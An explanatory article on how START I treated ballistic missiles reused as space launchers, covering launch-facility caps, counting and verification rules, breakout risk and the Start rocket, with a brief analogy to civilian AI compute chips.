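# Space-Launch Exemptions and Converted Missiles under START, and the Case of Civilian AI Compute

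## Missiles, space rockets and what arms treaties count

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I (signed in 1991) and New START (signed in 2010), limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. They covered heavy bombers, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, which are launched from land and have a range of more than 5,500 kilometers) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Both countries also had a peaceful use for old missiles, which can put satellites into orbit once their warheads are removed. Negotiators therefore had to decide whether a missile reused as a space rocket still counted as a missile, and under what conditions a state could keep and launch it.

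START I was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. New START took effect in February 2011 and expired in February 2026, according to NIPP (2026), a US defense-policy institute. Their rules still interest people outside rocketry because governments that regulate artificial intelligence face a similar problem. The computer chips that run ordinary commercial services can also train the most capable AI systems.

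### One booster, two payloads

Dunham and Wilson (2020), two analysts at the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, describe a missile system as a booster plus a weaponized payload. The booster does much the same work when the payload is a satellite. A booster consists of stages, each with its own engine and propellant. The first stage, at the bottom, drops away when its propellant runs out so that the next stage does not have to push its weight. Under START I's definitions annex, the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, a section of a missile is a stage only if it has a propulsion unit and can add more than 1,000 meters per second to the speed of its payload.

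While the engines burn, guidance instruments track the rocket's acceleration and steer it until the payload has the right speed and direction. A basic ballistic missile's payload gets no course correction after it separates, according to *The technical side of missiles*, an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Where the payload ends up therefore depends almost entirely on the few minutes before separation.

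The speeds are close. Dunham and Wilson put an ICBM at roughly 7,000 meters per second when its booster burns out, and a satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,800. Basic mechanics shows why. Ignore the air and the Earth's rotation, and suppose the rocket reaches full speed near the ground. The lowest speed *v* that carries a payload to its target is then

*v* = *v*₀ × √[2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))]

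where *v*₀ is the speed of a circular orbit at ground level, about 7,900 meters per second, and φ is the angle between launch point and target, measured at the center of the Earth. A range of 5,500 kilometers, the treaty threshold for an ICBM, needs about 6,100 meters per second, and 10,000 kilometers needs about 7,200. For a target on the opposite side of the globe φ is 180 degrees and *v* equals *v*₀. A missile that can hit any point on Earth is, near enough, a missile that can reach orbit.

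A shorter-range ICBM can make up the difference by carrying a lighter payload. The speed that a stage adds is its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass, and both masses include the payload. Suppose an upper stage has four tons of propellant, one ton of structure and an exhaust speed of 3,000 meters per second. With a one-ton payload, it adds about 3,300 meters per second (3,000 × ln(6/2)). With a half-ton payload, it adds about 3,900 (3,000 × ln(5.5/1.5)). The extra 600 meters per second is roughly the difference in speed between a 10,000-kilometer shot and a low orbit. Engineers can also add another small stage on top.

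Missiles and space launchers differ mostly at the front end. A missile follows a long arc that ends at the ground, whereas a space launcher bends its path until the satellite is moving parallel to the surface and stays in orbit. A warhead, unlike a satellite, has to come back through the atmosphere, at several kilometers per second, so it needs a reentry vehicle, the part of the payload that carries the weapon and survives the return. *Space Power Interests* (Hayes, 1997) lists a reentry vehicle, heat shields, and tracking and control as the technology a state needs to develop a long-range missile from a space launcher.

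Missiles and space launchers also differ in the accuracy they need. A satellite that arrives a few kilometers off its planned orbit is usually still useful. Early ballistic missiles also missed by kilometers, and their owners compensated with large nuclear warheads. By the end of the Cold War, however, the US Peacekeeper ICBM could land half its warheads within 100 meters of the aim point at a range of 10,000 kilometers. Armies also want missiles that are ready at short notice, which favors solid fuel, whereas a space launcher can be fueled on the pad.

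These gaps matter a good deal for a country with a space program and no missile force, but they mattered much less between the START parties, which already owned thousands of reentry vehicles, many of them made for these same boosters.

Early spaceflight relied on rockets developed as missiles. A derivative of the Soviet R-7, the first operational ICBM, launched Sputnik 1 in October 1957, more than a year before the missile entered service. The American Atlas, also an ICBM, put John Glenn into orbit in 1962. Titan II carried the two-man Gemini crews in 1965 and 1966 while other Titan IIs stood armed in silos. The US Air Force later refurbished retired Titan IIs to launch satellites. START I in effect did not restrict the Titan II.

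Export controls treat ballistic missiles and space rockets alike. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to restrain missile exports. Its handbook, MTCR (2017), puts both in its most restricted category if they can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometers. The category also includes their stages, engines and guidance systems. Outside observers have trouble telling the two apart. Before a North Korean launch, The Space Review reported an extensive debate over whether the rocket was a long-range missile or a space launcher, and looked for clues in its heading, performance and flight angle, most of which can be observed only after liftoff.

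### What START I limited

START I gave each side seven years to get down to the treaty's limits. The US government's commentary, which appears as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, gives the starting totals as of September 1990.

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | START I limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs and SLBMs with their launchers, plus deployed heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
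| Attributed warheads, total | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Heavy ICBMs | none | 308 | 154 |
| Throw-weight (the load the missiles can deliver), metric tons | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 |

START I counted "attributed" warheads, which were units of account. Each existing type of missile had an agreed number, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many warheads, whatever it actually carried. The agreed numbers for bombers were well below their real loads. The first 150 US bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though the treaty let each carry up to 20. A bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. A side at the 6,000-warhead limit therefore almost certainly had more than 6,000 weapons.

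The 1,600 figure counted each deployed missile together with its launcher, the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires it. Launchers had been the basis of strategic arms control since SALT I, the US-Soviet agreements of 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that those agreements froze ICBM silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that both governments wanted limits they could check without entering the other's territory. Silos suited this purpose because a satellite can photograph one far more easily than a missile in a shed. But counting launchers under SALT I left warheads unlimited, so each side could put several on every missile.

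START I still counted launchers and based its warhead numbers on them. Each deployed launcher counted as containing one missile even if its owner had taken the missile out, so a country could not remove a silo from the count by declaring it empty.

The treaty counted missiles regardless of their owners' intentions. It defined a ballistic missile as a "weapon-delivery vehicle", and if anyone had ever flight-tested or deployed one missile of a type as a weapon, every missile of that type qualified. An ICBM with a conventional warhead was still an ICBM. This was a practical choice, because intentions cannot be photographed and can change with an order. The negotiators were wary even of rules about capability when they could not verify it. For example, the treaty barred owners from putting a real missile into a silo used to train launch crews, but did not require that the silo be unable to launch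 one, because the American side concluded that it could not verify this even with highly intrusive inspections.

Counting hardware in this way is crude. A booster that its owner intends only for launching satellites counts the same as one aimed at a city, unless a separate rule treats it more leniently.

### Breakout

START I's central limits applied to deployed forces. The treaty set no overall ceiling on spare missiles for silos or submarines and did not require states to destroy them. A state could legally store spare missiles and, if it decided to abandon the treaty, load them into launchers before the other side could respond. Arms controllers call this rapid rise above the limits "breakout".

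Breakout takes launchers, warheads, loading equipment and time as well as stored missiles, and START I constrained several of these. At each silo base a party could keep either two spare missiles with six sets of loading equipment or four spares with two sets. This was meant to hinder rapid reload, which for a silo meant putting in a new missile within 12 hours. Negotiators worried more about mobile missiles, which can be launched from trucks instead of silos, and the treaty capped spare mobile missiles at 250. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that US officials did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty and feared that some could stay hidden. The caps on space launch facilities were also a response to the fear of breakout.

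How much breakout matters depends on how many weapons it adds and how quickly. Suppose a state held 50 uncounted missiles able to carry ten warheads each. Deploying them would add about 3 percent of the limit on delivery vehicles and 500 warheads, or about 8 percent of the limit on warheads. Against thousands of weapons, that might change little. The American test for a verifiable treaty is whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. By that test, a small stock outside the limits can be tolerable if the other side can see it and if putting it to military use would take long enough for that side to respond.

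### How each side checked the other

Most of the information came from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, ships, aircraft and ground stations. START I forbade each party to interfere with the other's systems or to use concealment that impeded verification. It also required a party, on request, to open the roofs of its mobile-missile shelters within 12 hours and leave the launchers visible to satellites.

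The parties used notifications to share information that satellites could not collect. They exchanged a database of missiles, launchers and sites, and then reported changes to it, movements between declared sites, flight tests, and conversions or eliminations. They sent these reports through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently connected offices that the two governments had set up in 1987.

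Inspectors then checked the declarations on the ground. The treaty provided for twelve types of inspection, with yearly quotas. It allowed, for instance, fifteen visits a year to confirm the data and ten to confirm that a deployed missile carried no more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it. Monitors were also stationed permanently outside plants that assembled mobile ICBMs.

The two sides took questions that the treaty text left open to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), where they discussed suspected violations and agreed on technical changes. The JCIC could not impose a ruling on either side. If one side objected to the other's deployment of a new kind of weapon, the deploying side had to try to resolve the objection, but it could deploy the weapon before doing so.

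### AI compute

Chips for artificial intelligence pose a similar problem of identification. An AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions in parallel, and companies link thousands of them in data centers to form clusters. Work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training creates or improves a model by running data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers, and the total FLOP measures the size of the run. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Both consist largely of the same matrix arithmetic, so one chip can do either. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as a yardstick and express a mixed stock of chips as a number of "H100-equivalents". An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. If 30,000 of them worked at 40 percent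 of that rate, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. The same chips could spend those months serving a chatbot or screening drug candidates. A frontier training run, which aims to produce one of the most capable models in existence, needs more from the cluster than most services do, especially fast connections between the chips, because they must keep exchanging results. But large commercial clusters often have such connections already, and their owners can switch between uses by loading different software.

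## START I's capped exemption for space launch

SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), exempted space launchers before START I did. It limited each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, and the ceiling was to drop to 2,250 in 1981. Under Article VII, the limit did not cover launchers for testing missiles or training crews, or "space vehicle launchers for exploration and use of outer space". Here too, "launcher" means the pad or silo, not the rocket.

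SALT II's only condition on space launchers was that neither side could convert them into ICBM launchers that counted toward the treaty's limits. It did not limit their number or growth, but it barred each side from increasing its test and training launchers by 15 percent or more.

Leaving out a numerical limit was tolerable in a treaty that mainly limited launchers, because turning a satellite pad into a missile silo takes months of digging that the other side's satellites can photograph. But the exemption depended on a launcher's purpose, and the same pad can launch an R-7 carrying either a satellite or a warhead. The treaty's list of definitions also had no entry for a space vehicle launcher.

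A rocket bound for orbit could also carry a weapon. At its test range at Tyura-Tam in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union had 18 launchers for "fractional orbital" missiles, which would carry a nuclear weapon into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. SALT II banned these missiles and required the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of the launchers, but allowed it to convert the other six for missile tests.

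Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honored its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### The three caps

START I replaced the open-ended exemption with numerical limits. According to the US government's commentary, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, both sides considered using ICBMs and SLBMs for space launch "valid and economical". They also recognized that the same missiles could go back to carrying weapons, so they capped the practice to limit the potential for breakout. The Soviet Union in particular was about to have many spare missiles, since it could keep those it removed from silos as it made its cuts.

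The caps are in Article IV(4) of START I, formally the US-Soviet *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. They apply to each side separately.

Clause (a) allowed up to five space launch facilities. START I defined such a facility as a specified site from which ICBMs or SLBMs deliver objects into the upper atmosphere or space, so the rule also covered research flights that never reached orbit. A site that launched only purpose-built space rockets did not need to be listed as one. The facilities also had to be located away from ICBM bases.

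Clause (b) allowed a country up to 20 launchers in total across its facilities, of which no more than ten could be silo or mobile launchers. The rest had to be soft-site launchers, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos, such as open pads. A country could put all 20 at one facility or spread them over five.

Neither the treaty nor the US commentary explains the lower number for silos and mobile launchers, but their military value is a likely reason. A silo protects a missile from attack and can keep it ready for years, and a mobile launcher can drive away and hide. A rocket on an open pad is unprotected and visible to satellites. START I restricted open pads by location instead. Apart from six unused launchers at Cape Canaveral, they could stand only at test ranges and space launch facilities, and each side had to eliminate any others within 60 days after the treaty took effect.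 A permitted pad could serve several types of missile, whereas a silo counted as the launcher of one type.

Clause (c) barred a facility from holding more ICBMs and SLBMs than it had launchers. A site with two silos, for example, could hold two missiles, including any already in the silos. A third had to stay elsewhere until one of the two was launched or removed. If a country stored and moved a type of missile in stages, the first stage alone counted as a missile. The clause prevented countries from stockpiling reloads beside their launchers, and it meant that the five facilities together could hold no more than 20 missiles, apart from the retired types described below.

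None of the clauses limits how often a country may launch. If each silo took two months to prepare for its next flight, ten silos could launch 60 rockets a year without ever holding more than ten missiles. A high launch rate was no great worry to the other side, since every launch used up a missile.

Clause (c) did not apply to "retired" types of missile unless they were mobile. A type became retired when its owner had eliminated or converted all its launchers except those at test ranges and space launch facilities. "Former" types, which their owners had withdrawn before the treaty took effect, were treated the same way. A country could therefore store any number of these missiles at a space launch facility, although their launchers still counted toward the 20. The US commentary mentions one launcher that did not count, a Minuteman I launcher at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

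The exception for retired types makes sense if the number of launchers limits how many missiles a country can fire. Once a missile's silos are gone, it can be fired in a crisis only from the few launchers that remain. Countries still had silos that fitted the missiles they kept in service. The SS-18, a Soviet heavy ICBM with ten warheads, stayed in service as long as START I lasted, so clause (c) applied to it throughout.

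Article V of START I also barred each side from flight-testing missiles with reentry vehicles from a space launch facility. Without this ban, a country could have practiced warhead delivery from sites that the other side could not inspect. The ban depended partly on purpose. A capsule that brings scientific samples back from space also survives reentry, but it is not a reentry vehicle under the treaty because it was not designed to deliver a weapon or to test such delivery. Article V separately banned systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit or a fraction of an orbit.

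### Why a silo at a space launch facility did not count

The exemption from the central limits comes from the definitions annex, since Article IV(4) contains only caps. START I's central limits covered only deployed forces, so the definition of "deployed" determined what counted. In the US State Department's edition of the annex, a deployed ICBM is one in a deployed launcher, and a deployed launcher is any silo other than a test silo, a training silo or "a silo launcher located at a space launch facility". A missile in such a silo was therefore non-deployed, even if it was fueled and ready to launch.

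An SS-18 in a silo at an ordinary missile base counted as one toward the limit of 1,600, one toward the separate limit of 154 heavy ICBMs, and ten warheads toward the limit of 6,000. Its throw-weight also counted. The same missile in an identical silo at a space launch facility added nothing to any of these totals.

Article IV(4) took a missile in a space-launch silo out of the central count solely because of its location. It did not require the owner to alter the rocket, remove the fittings for warheads or prove that a satellite was waiting for it. The missile was still an ICBM, because START I classed missiles by type, not payload.

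START I also restricted missiles outside the central count. Non-deployed missiles could be only at certain kinds of declared site or in transit between them, and each transit could last no more than 30 days. Mobile launchers at space launch facilities counted toward the general cap of 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, and their missiles normally counted toward the cap of 250 spare mobile missiles. A mobile launcher used for satellites therefore took up part of an allowance that the armed forces might want for their own spares.

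START I relied on location and a fixed numerical limit where a space rocket and a weapon were the same object, but it took a different approach to mobile launchers built specially for space rockets. Neither side had such launchers in 1991. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the launchers and their boosters had to differ from missile hardware in ways that satellites could observe. The launchers could not contain an ICBM or SLBM, and they had to stay away from mobile-missile bases. The treaty set no fixed number for them, but production and storage could not exceed "space launch requirements". That phrase is vague, but precision mattered less because the hardware was visibly different.

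### Changing the numbers

START I's caps on facilities and launchers, in clauses (a) and (b), both apply "unless otherwise agreed". According to the US commentary, the parties found their future launch needs hard to predict, so they left themselves a way to raise or lower these numbers without amending the treaty. Clause (c), which ties missiles to launchers, does not contain this phrase.

The parties used this option in 2001, when JCIC Agreement 45 raised the cap on silos and mobile launchers at space launch facilities from ten to 12. The agreement appears in the collection that begins with the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*. At most ten of the 12 could be mobile, so the increase made room only for more silos. The overall limit stayed at 20 launchers, so a country that used all 12 places had eight left for open pads.

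Representatives of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreement in Geneva on July 17, 2001, and it took effect that day. The last three had joined the treaty after the Soviet Union broke up. The text gives no reason for the change. The US Department of Defense's list of JCIC agreements, numbered up to 55, includes no other title about space launch facilities.

The US commentary also gives no reason for the original caps of five facilities, 20 launchers, and ten silos and mobile launchers. It does explain some of START I's other numbers, several of which reflect existing practice. The two options for spare missiles and loading equipment at silo bases, for example, accommodated what the Soviet Union already did there. The United States could keep four engineering models of silos at a repair site in Utah because it wanted to support four types of ICBM at once.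 Each side could have 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles, although neither had more than ten in 1990. The space-launch caps may likewise reflect existing plans with some room to grow, but this is a guess.

### Checking a site that inspectors could not enter

START I closed space launch facilities to inspectors. Inspectors could normally return to a missile base after its owner had eliminated it, but an agreed statement barred them from any part of the base that the owner had turned into a space launch facility.

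The US commentary does not explain the choice. One possible reason is secrecy about payloads, since both countries launched military satellites. Test ranges, where each side also kept missiles and launchers that did not count toward the central limits, were open to inspection.

| Launchers outside the central limits | Cap on launchers | Cap on missiles | Open to inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space launch facilities | 20, of which ten silo or mobile (12 from 2001) | One for each launcher at the same facility | No |
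| Test ranges, from the eighth year | 40, of which 20 fixed and 20 mobile | 25 | Yes |
| Training launchers | 60, silo and mobile together | No real missiles, only inert models | Not silos |

Inspectors had limited access even at test ranges. Under JCIC Agreement 2 (1992), they could look over the whole site but examine only one of the silos that the owner declared empty.

For the closed sites, each side had to rely first on declarations. The parties listed their space launch facilities, with the launchers and missiles at each, in the treaty's database. When the data changed, the owner had to send a notification giving the number and type of items, their location and the date. For mobile missiles, it also had to give each missile's identifying number.

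These reports let the other side calculate how many missiles should be at a facility by taking the earlier number, adding arrivals, and subtracting launches and departures. Suppose a site starts the year empty, its owner declares six arrivals, and four rockets fly. Two missiles should be left, so the site needs at least two launchers. The other side could count the launches for itself, because a large rocket is very hard to hide from satellites that detect engine heat. It could also inspect many of the places the missiles came from, including bases and storage facilities. To hide an extra missile at a space launch facility, the owner would have had to take it from one of those places without leaving a gap in the records, or build it in secret.

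START I accounted less completely for retired missile types. Its definition of a transit excluded them, and so did its list of permitted locations, except for retired mobile missiles. A country could therefore move old silo missiles with fewer restrictions and keep more of them at a launch site than it had launchers. The main protection was the cap on launchers, which were easier to see than missiles.

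Satellites could watch for new silos, extra pads and unusual traffic. START I's ban on concealment that impeded verification also applied at space launch facilities. But satellite cameras could not see through the roof of an assembly building or a closed silo door. Satellites could therefore confirm the number of launchers better than the number of missiles, and they could reveal little about a payload under its protective cover.

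Once a rocket took off, the other side could learn more from telemetry, the measurements that a missile sends by radio or records during flight. START I defined a flight test as the launch and subsequent flight of a missile, which is broad enough to include a space launch. Each side had to broadcast the telemetry from its flight tests, normally without encryption, and give the other side recordings. The Thirty-first Agreed Statement applied the telemetry rules to space launches until the payload reached orbit, so the owner could keep a satellite's later signals private.

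Telemetry shows how fast a rocket accelerates, when its engines stop and when its stages separate. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so an analyst who knows the thrust of an upper stage can work out how much it is carrying. If a stage with a thrust of 100,000 newtons accelerates at 20 meters per second squared, the stage and its payload together have a mass of five metric tons (leaving out gravity). The data also help analysts interpret flights that release several satellites. A rocket may maneuver between releases, much as a missile does when it sends warheads toward different targets, but a satellite launch puts its payloads into orbit, while a missile's warheads fall back to the ground.

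This evidence is available only after liftoff. It could show that the last ten flights had carried satellites, but not what the eleventh missile, still in its silo, would carry. Inspectors could have searched the buildings for undeclared missiles, but they too would have learned little about future launches, because the owner could fit a warhead after they left. The small number of launchers did more to limit that risk than anything inspectors might have seen.

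### How much breakout the exemption allowed

Twenty launchers equal 1.25 percent of the 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles that START I allowed. The share of warheads depends on the missile. The treaty allowed at most ten warheads per missile, and the SS-18 carried ten.

| If a country armed every missile | Missiles | Warheads | Share of the 6,000-warhead limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten silos with one-warhead missiles | 10 | 10 | 0.2% |
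| Ten silos with SS-19s (six warheads each) | 10 | 60 | 1.0% |
| Ten silos with SS-18s | 10 | 100 | 1.7% |
| Twelve silos with SS-18s, after the 2001 change | 12 | 120 | 2.0% |
| All 20 launchers with ten-warhead missiles | 20 | 200 | 3.3% |

The last row is a theoretical maximum, since reaching it would require open pads or other launchers suited to ten-warhead missiles. Even ten SS-18 silos would have been hard to arrange, because START I banned additional silos for heavy ICBMs, except as replacements in exceptional circumstances. The Soviet Union also had to destroy 154 SS-18 silos and could not save any of them by declaring them part of a space launch facility.

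The exemption is larger when measured against narrower limits. Ten SS-18s are 6.5 percent of the 154 heavy ICBMs the treaty allowed. At 8.8 metric tons each, their combined throw-weight is 88 tons, or 2.4 percent of the 3,600-ton limit. An American planner worried mainly about heavy missiles would have cared more about these silos than one who looked only at the total warhead count.

Still, other parts of START I left much more room for breakout. The lenient counting of US cruise-missile bombers could leave up to 1,500 weapons uncounted (ten on each of 150 aircraft). Each side could also reduce the number of warheads attributed to some of its missiles, by up to 1,250 in all, and a country that abandoned the treaty could try to put the removed warheads back. In some cases it would first have needed new platforms to hold them, because START I required it to destroy the old ones. Either allowance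 was more than ten times the 100 warheads of ten SS-18s.

To arm the space-launch missiles, crews would also have had to replace satellites with reentry vehicles, bring in nuclear warheads and load new flight instructions. But Article IV(4) capped launchers and missiles, not physical warheads, so the treaty did not guarantee that this would take long. A country that had prepared the parts in advance might have finished the work inside closed buildings before the other side noticed.

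The risk grows when the exemptions are added together. After the seven-year reduction period, each side could have 25 missiles at test ranges and 20 at space launch facilities, not counting most retired and former types. If all 45 had carried ten warheads, they would have added 450 warheads, or 7.5 percent of the treaty's warhead limit.

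## Which space rockets START I treated as missiles

START I's caps on space launch facilities applied to ICBMs and SLBMs, so the parties needed a way to tell when a space rocket still counted as one of those missiles. An ordinary SS-18 with a satellite on top clearly did. But engineers often alter a missile before using it to launch satellites, such as by adding a stage to reach orbit or putting old missile motors on top of a new first stage. The 1991 treaty text had no general rule for rockets built in these ways.

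The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) agreed on a rule for space rockets in Geneva on September 28, 1995. The rule is Joint Statement 21 in the US State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*. If a space rocket contained the first stage of a listed ICBM or SLBM, the whole rocket counted as a missile of that type. Listed types were those with an entry in Annex F of the treaty's database, which held technical data on each side's missiles. If a rocket contained only upper stages from a missile, the treaty did not apply to it.

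### Why the first stage

Suppose engineers divide a three-stage ICBM between two space rockets. Rocket A gets the missile's first stage and new upper stages. Rocket B gets a new first stage with the missile's other two stages on top. START I treated rocket A as the original ICBM, so the usual location limits and telemetry rules applied to it. They did not apply to rocket B, although it contained two of the missile's three stages.

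Joint Statement 21 does not explain why the first stage was chosen, but the choice fitted the way START I already worked. The United States stored and moved all its ICBMs and SLBMs in stages, and for such missiles the first stage alone counted as the missile. Under Joint Statement 26 (1996), inspectors could also confirm the type of a partly assembled or partly dismantled missile by looking at and measuring its first stage.

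An ICBM also can't reach another continent without its first stage. Suppose each of three stages adds 2,400 meters per second, ignoring losses to gravity and air resistance. The complete missile would reach 7,200 meters per second, enough for a range of about 10,000 kilometers. The two upper stages alone would reach 4,800 meters per second, enough for about 2,900 kilometers, roughly half the treaty's threshold for an ICBM. The two countries had already banned land-based missiles of that range in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

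START I had procedures for converting heavy bombers to other roles but none for converting ballistic missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*. An owner could stop a missile from counting under the treaty by launching or destroying it, but not by reclassifying it as a space rocket.

START I did not count training models because they could not fly. A training model of the SS-25, a Soviet mobile ICBM with one warhead, had two holes through its canister and another through the casing of its first-stage motor into inert propellant. A space rocket needs a working first stage, so its owner cannot prove it harmless this way.

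### The Start rocket and the SS-25

The parties immediately applied the new rule to Start, a Russian space rocket built from the SS-25. (The name is Russian for "launch" and is unrelated to the treaty's.) Start contained the first stage of a listed ICBM, so it counted as an SS-25. Since the SS-25 was a mobile type, a Start rocket awaiting launch also counted toward the limit of 250 spare mobile missiles.

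Start's packaging caused a larger problem. Russia kept its SS-25s fully assembled in launch canisters, the tubes used to transport and fire them. For missiles kept this way, START I counted the assembled missile in its canister, not the first stage. Soviet negotiators had insisted throughout the talks that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile.

Counting only assembled missiles could have left a loophole. Ten first stages in one building and ten sets of upper stages in another would have counted as zero missiles, even though workers could assemble them later. The Twenty-eighth Agreed Statement, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, closed it. If a type of missile was counted only when assembled, its owner could keep first stages apart from the other stages only at a few kinds of places, such as production plants, motor test sites and elimination facilities.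 If a separate first stage turned up anywhere else, every missile of that type would from then on count as one kept in stages, "unless otherwise agreed".

The Start rocket traveled in a two-section canister. One section held the SS-25's first and second stages and a new stage, and the other held the SS-25's third stage and another new stage. The first stage was therefore separate from the third when the rocket left the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, where Russia assembled it. Under a literal reading of the Twenty-eighth Agreed Statement, one satellite rocket could have changed the counting rule for every SS-25 in Russia.

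The total would not have changed much at first, since an assembled SS-25 has exactly one first stage, but loose first stages would have started to count as missiles. Counting might also have started at a different plant. START I counted an ICBM once it left its production facility. For a missile kept in stages, that meant the plant that assembled the first stage, which was not necessarily the one that assembled the whole missile.

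The parties avoided the change by using the words "unless otherwise agreed". In Joint Statement 21, they agreed that Start would not affect the counting of other SS-25s. In return, Russia had to keep, store and move the rocket's two canister sections only together until crews prepared it for launch at a space launch facility or test range. This condition prevented Russia from using the space program to justify stockpiling SS-25 first stages separately. The agreement covered rockets that had left Votkinsk after March 1, 1995, almost seven months before the JCIC adopted it.

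The parties also agreed that joining the two sections before launch was not "assembly". START I defined a production facility partly as a place where workers join a missile's stages and load it into its canister, so without the agreement, a launch site could arguably have counted as a production facility. Other space rockets whose first stages traveled separately would each need their own agreement.

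### Altered missiles and the reentry-vehicle test

Start had five stages, three from the SS-25 and two new ones. Under START I's definitions, an ICBM or SLBM was a new type if it differed from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

| Feature | Difference needed for a new type |
|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any |
| Propellant in any stage | Solid instead of liquid, or the reverse |
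| Launch weight | At least 10% |
| Length without the front section | At least 10% |
| Length of the first stage | At least 10% |
| Diameter of the first stage | At least 5% |
| Throw-weight | An increase of at least 21%, with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length |

Smaller changes, of more than 3 percent in any dimension, could make a missile a "variant" of an existing type. Under these definitions, almost any converted booster would be a variant or a new type, and its owner would have to supply more data and exhibit the missile to the other side.

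Joint Statement 21 made an exception for space rockets. A converted booster could differ from the original missile in its stages, dimensions, propellant, launch weight or throw-weight without counting as a variant or a new type, as long as its owner never flight-tested it with a reentry vehicle. It did not need its own entry in Annex F, and its owner did not have to exhibit it.

The choice of a reentry-vehicle test makes sense. A satellite launch shows that the engines fire and the stages separate, but not whether a warhead will survive reentry and land near its target. A military that wanted a reliable weapon would need to test this, and the other side would have a good chance of noticing because its radars could track the object coming down. START I already banned such tests at space launch facilities, so the owner would probably have to use a test range, which inspectors could visit.

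If the owner carried out such a test, the rocket would lose its exception and the ordinary definitions would apply. A five-stage rocket based on the SS-25 would then be a new type of ICBM. It might count as carrying more than one warhead even if it had carried only one in the test. START I set a minimum count by dividing 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounding down. In an example from the US commentary on the treaty's articles, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a new ICBM with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms counts as carrying at least four warheads (440 ÷ 100 = 4.4).

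An owner therefore could not use the exception to develop a new missile openly. It could still arm a converted booster without testing it first, but START I already counted such a rocket as a missile of its original type.

### What the owner had to disclose

Although converted boosters needed no entry in Annex F, Joint Statement 21 did require their owners to provide technical data, development plans and photographs in advance. Drawings would do until there was a rocket to photograph. The statement did not specify the technical data or set a deadline. The parties did both in Joint Statement 31, on March 3, 1999. At a minimum, the owner had to provide:

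- the rocket's name or designation
- the type of ICBM or SLBM that supplied its first stage
- the total number of stages
- the origin of any upper stage that came from an ICBM or SLBM
- the rocket's length, if it had no canister
- the combined length of the rocket and canister, if it had one
- the length of each canister section, if the sections traveled separately
- the length and diameter of the canister
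- the type of launcher or launch method
- the calculated weight of the fueled rocket without its payload

The owner could leave out anything that matched the original missile's data in Annex F.

The information was due ten days before the rocket first left a missile production plant or ten days before its first assembly anywhere else, including at a space launch facility, whichever was later. For rockets that already existed, the deadline was no earlier than 30 days after the statement took effect. If a rocket's parts left the plant in June and crews first assembled it at a launch site on September 11, its owner had until September 1 to send the information.

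Most of the ten items describe what the rocket looks like and where its stages came from. They would help an analyst recognize it in a satellite photograph or an inspector tell it from an ordinary missile. None concerns the payload, the intended orbit or the customer, because the parties had chosen a rule that did not require them to know a launch's purpose.

### Three rockets outside the treaty

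START I did not cover Titan II, STARS or Pegasus, each for a different reason. The Titan II was a complete ICBM, STARS was built partly from old missile stages, and Pegasus was entirely new.

The treaty's articles listed each side's existing missile types and a few "former" types, but not the Titan II, which the United States had withdrawn from service before the treaty. In April 1990, US negotiators told the Soviet side that only one Titan II launcher remained, a museum exhibit in Green Valley, Arizona, that could not launch anything. Both sides accepted the lists as complete, so the treaty in effect did not apply to the Titan II. It would have applied if the United States had redeployed the missile or altered it enough to make it a new type or a variant of an existing one.

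The Titan II and the Soviet SS-9 both met the definition of a former type, but the parties left them off the list because they planned to use them only for space launch. The two missiles they listed, the American Minuteman I and Polaris A-3, could carry reentry vehicles on research flights without becoming new types. A Titan II or an SS-9 would have become a new type after a single such flight. The parties thus gave up reentry-vehicle tests on these two missiles and in return could launch satellites with them without START restrictions.

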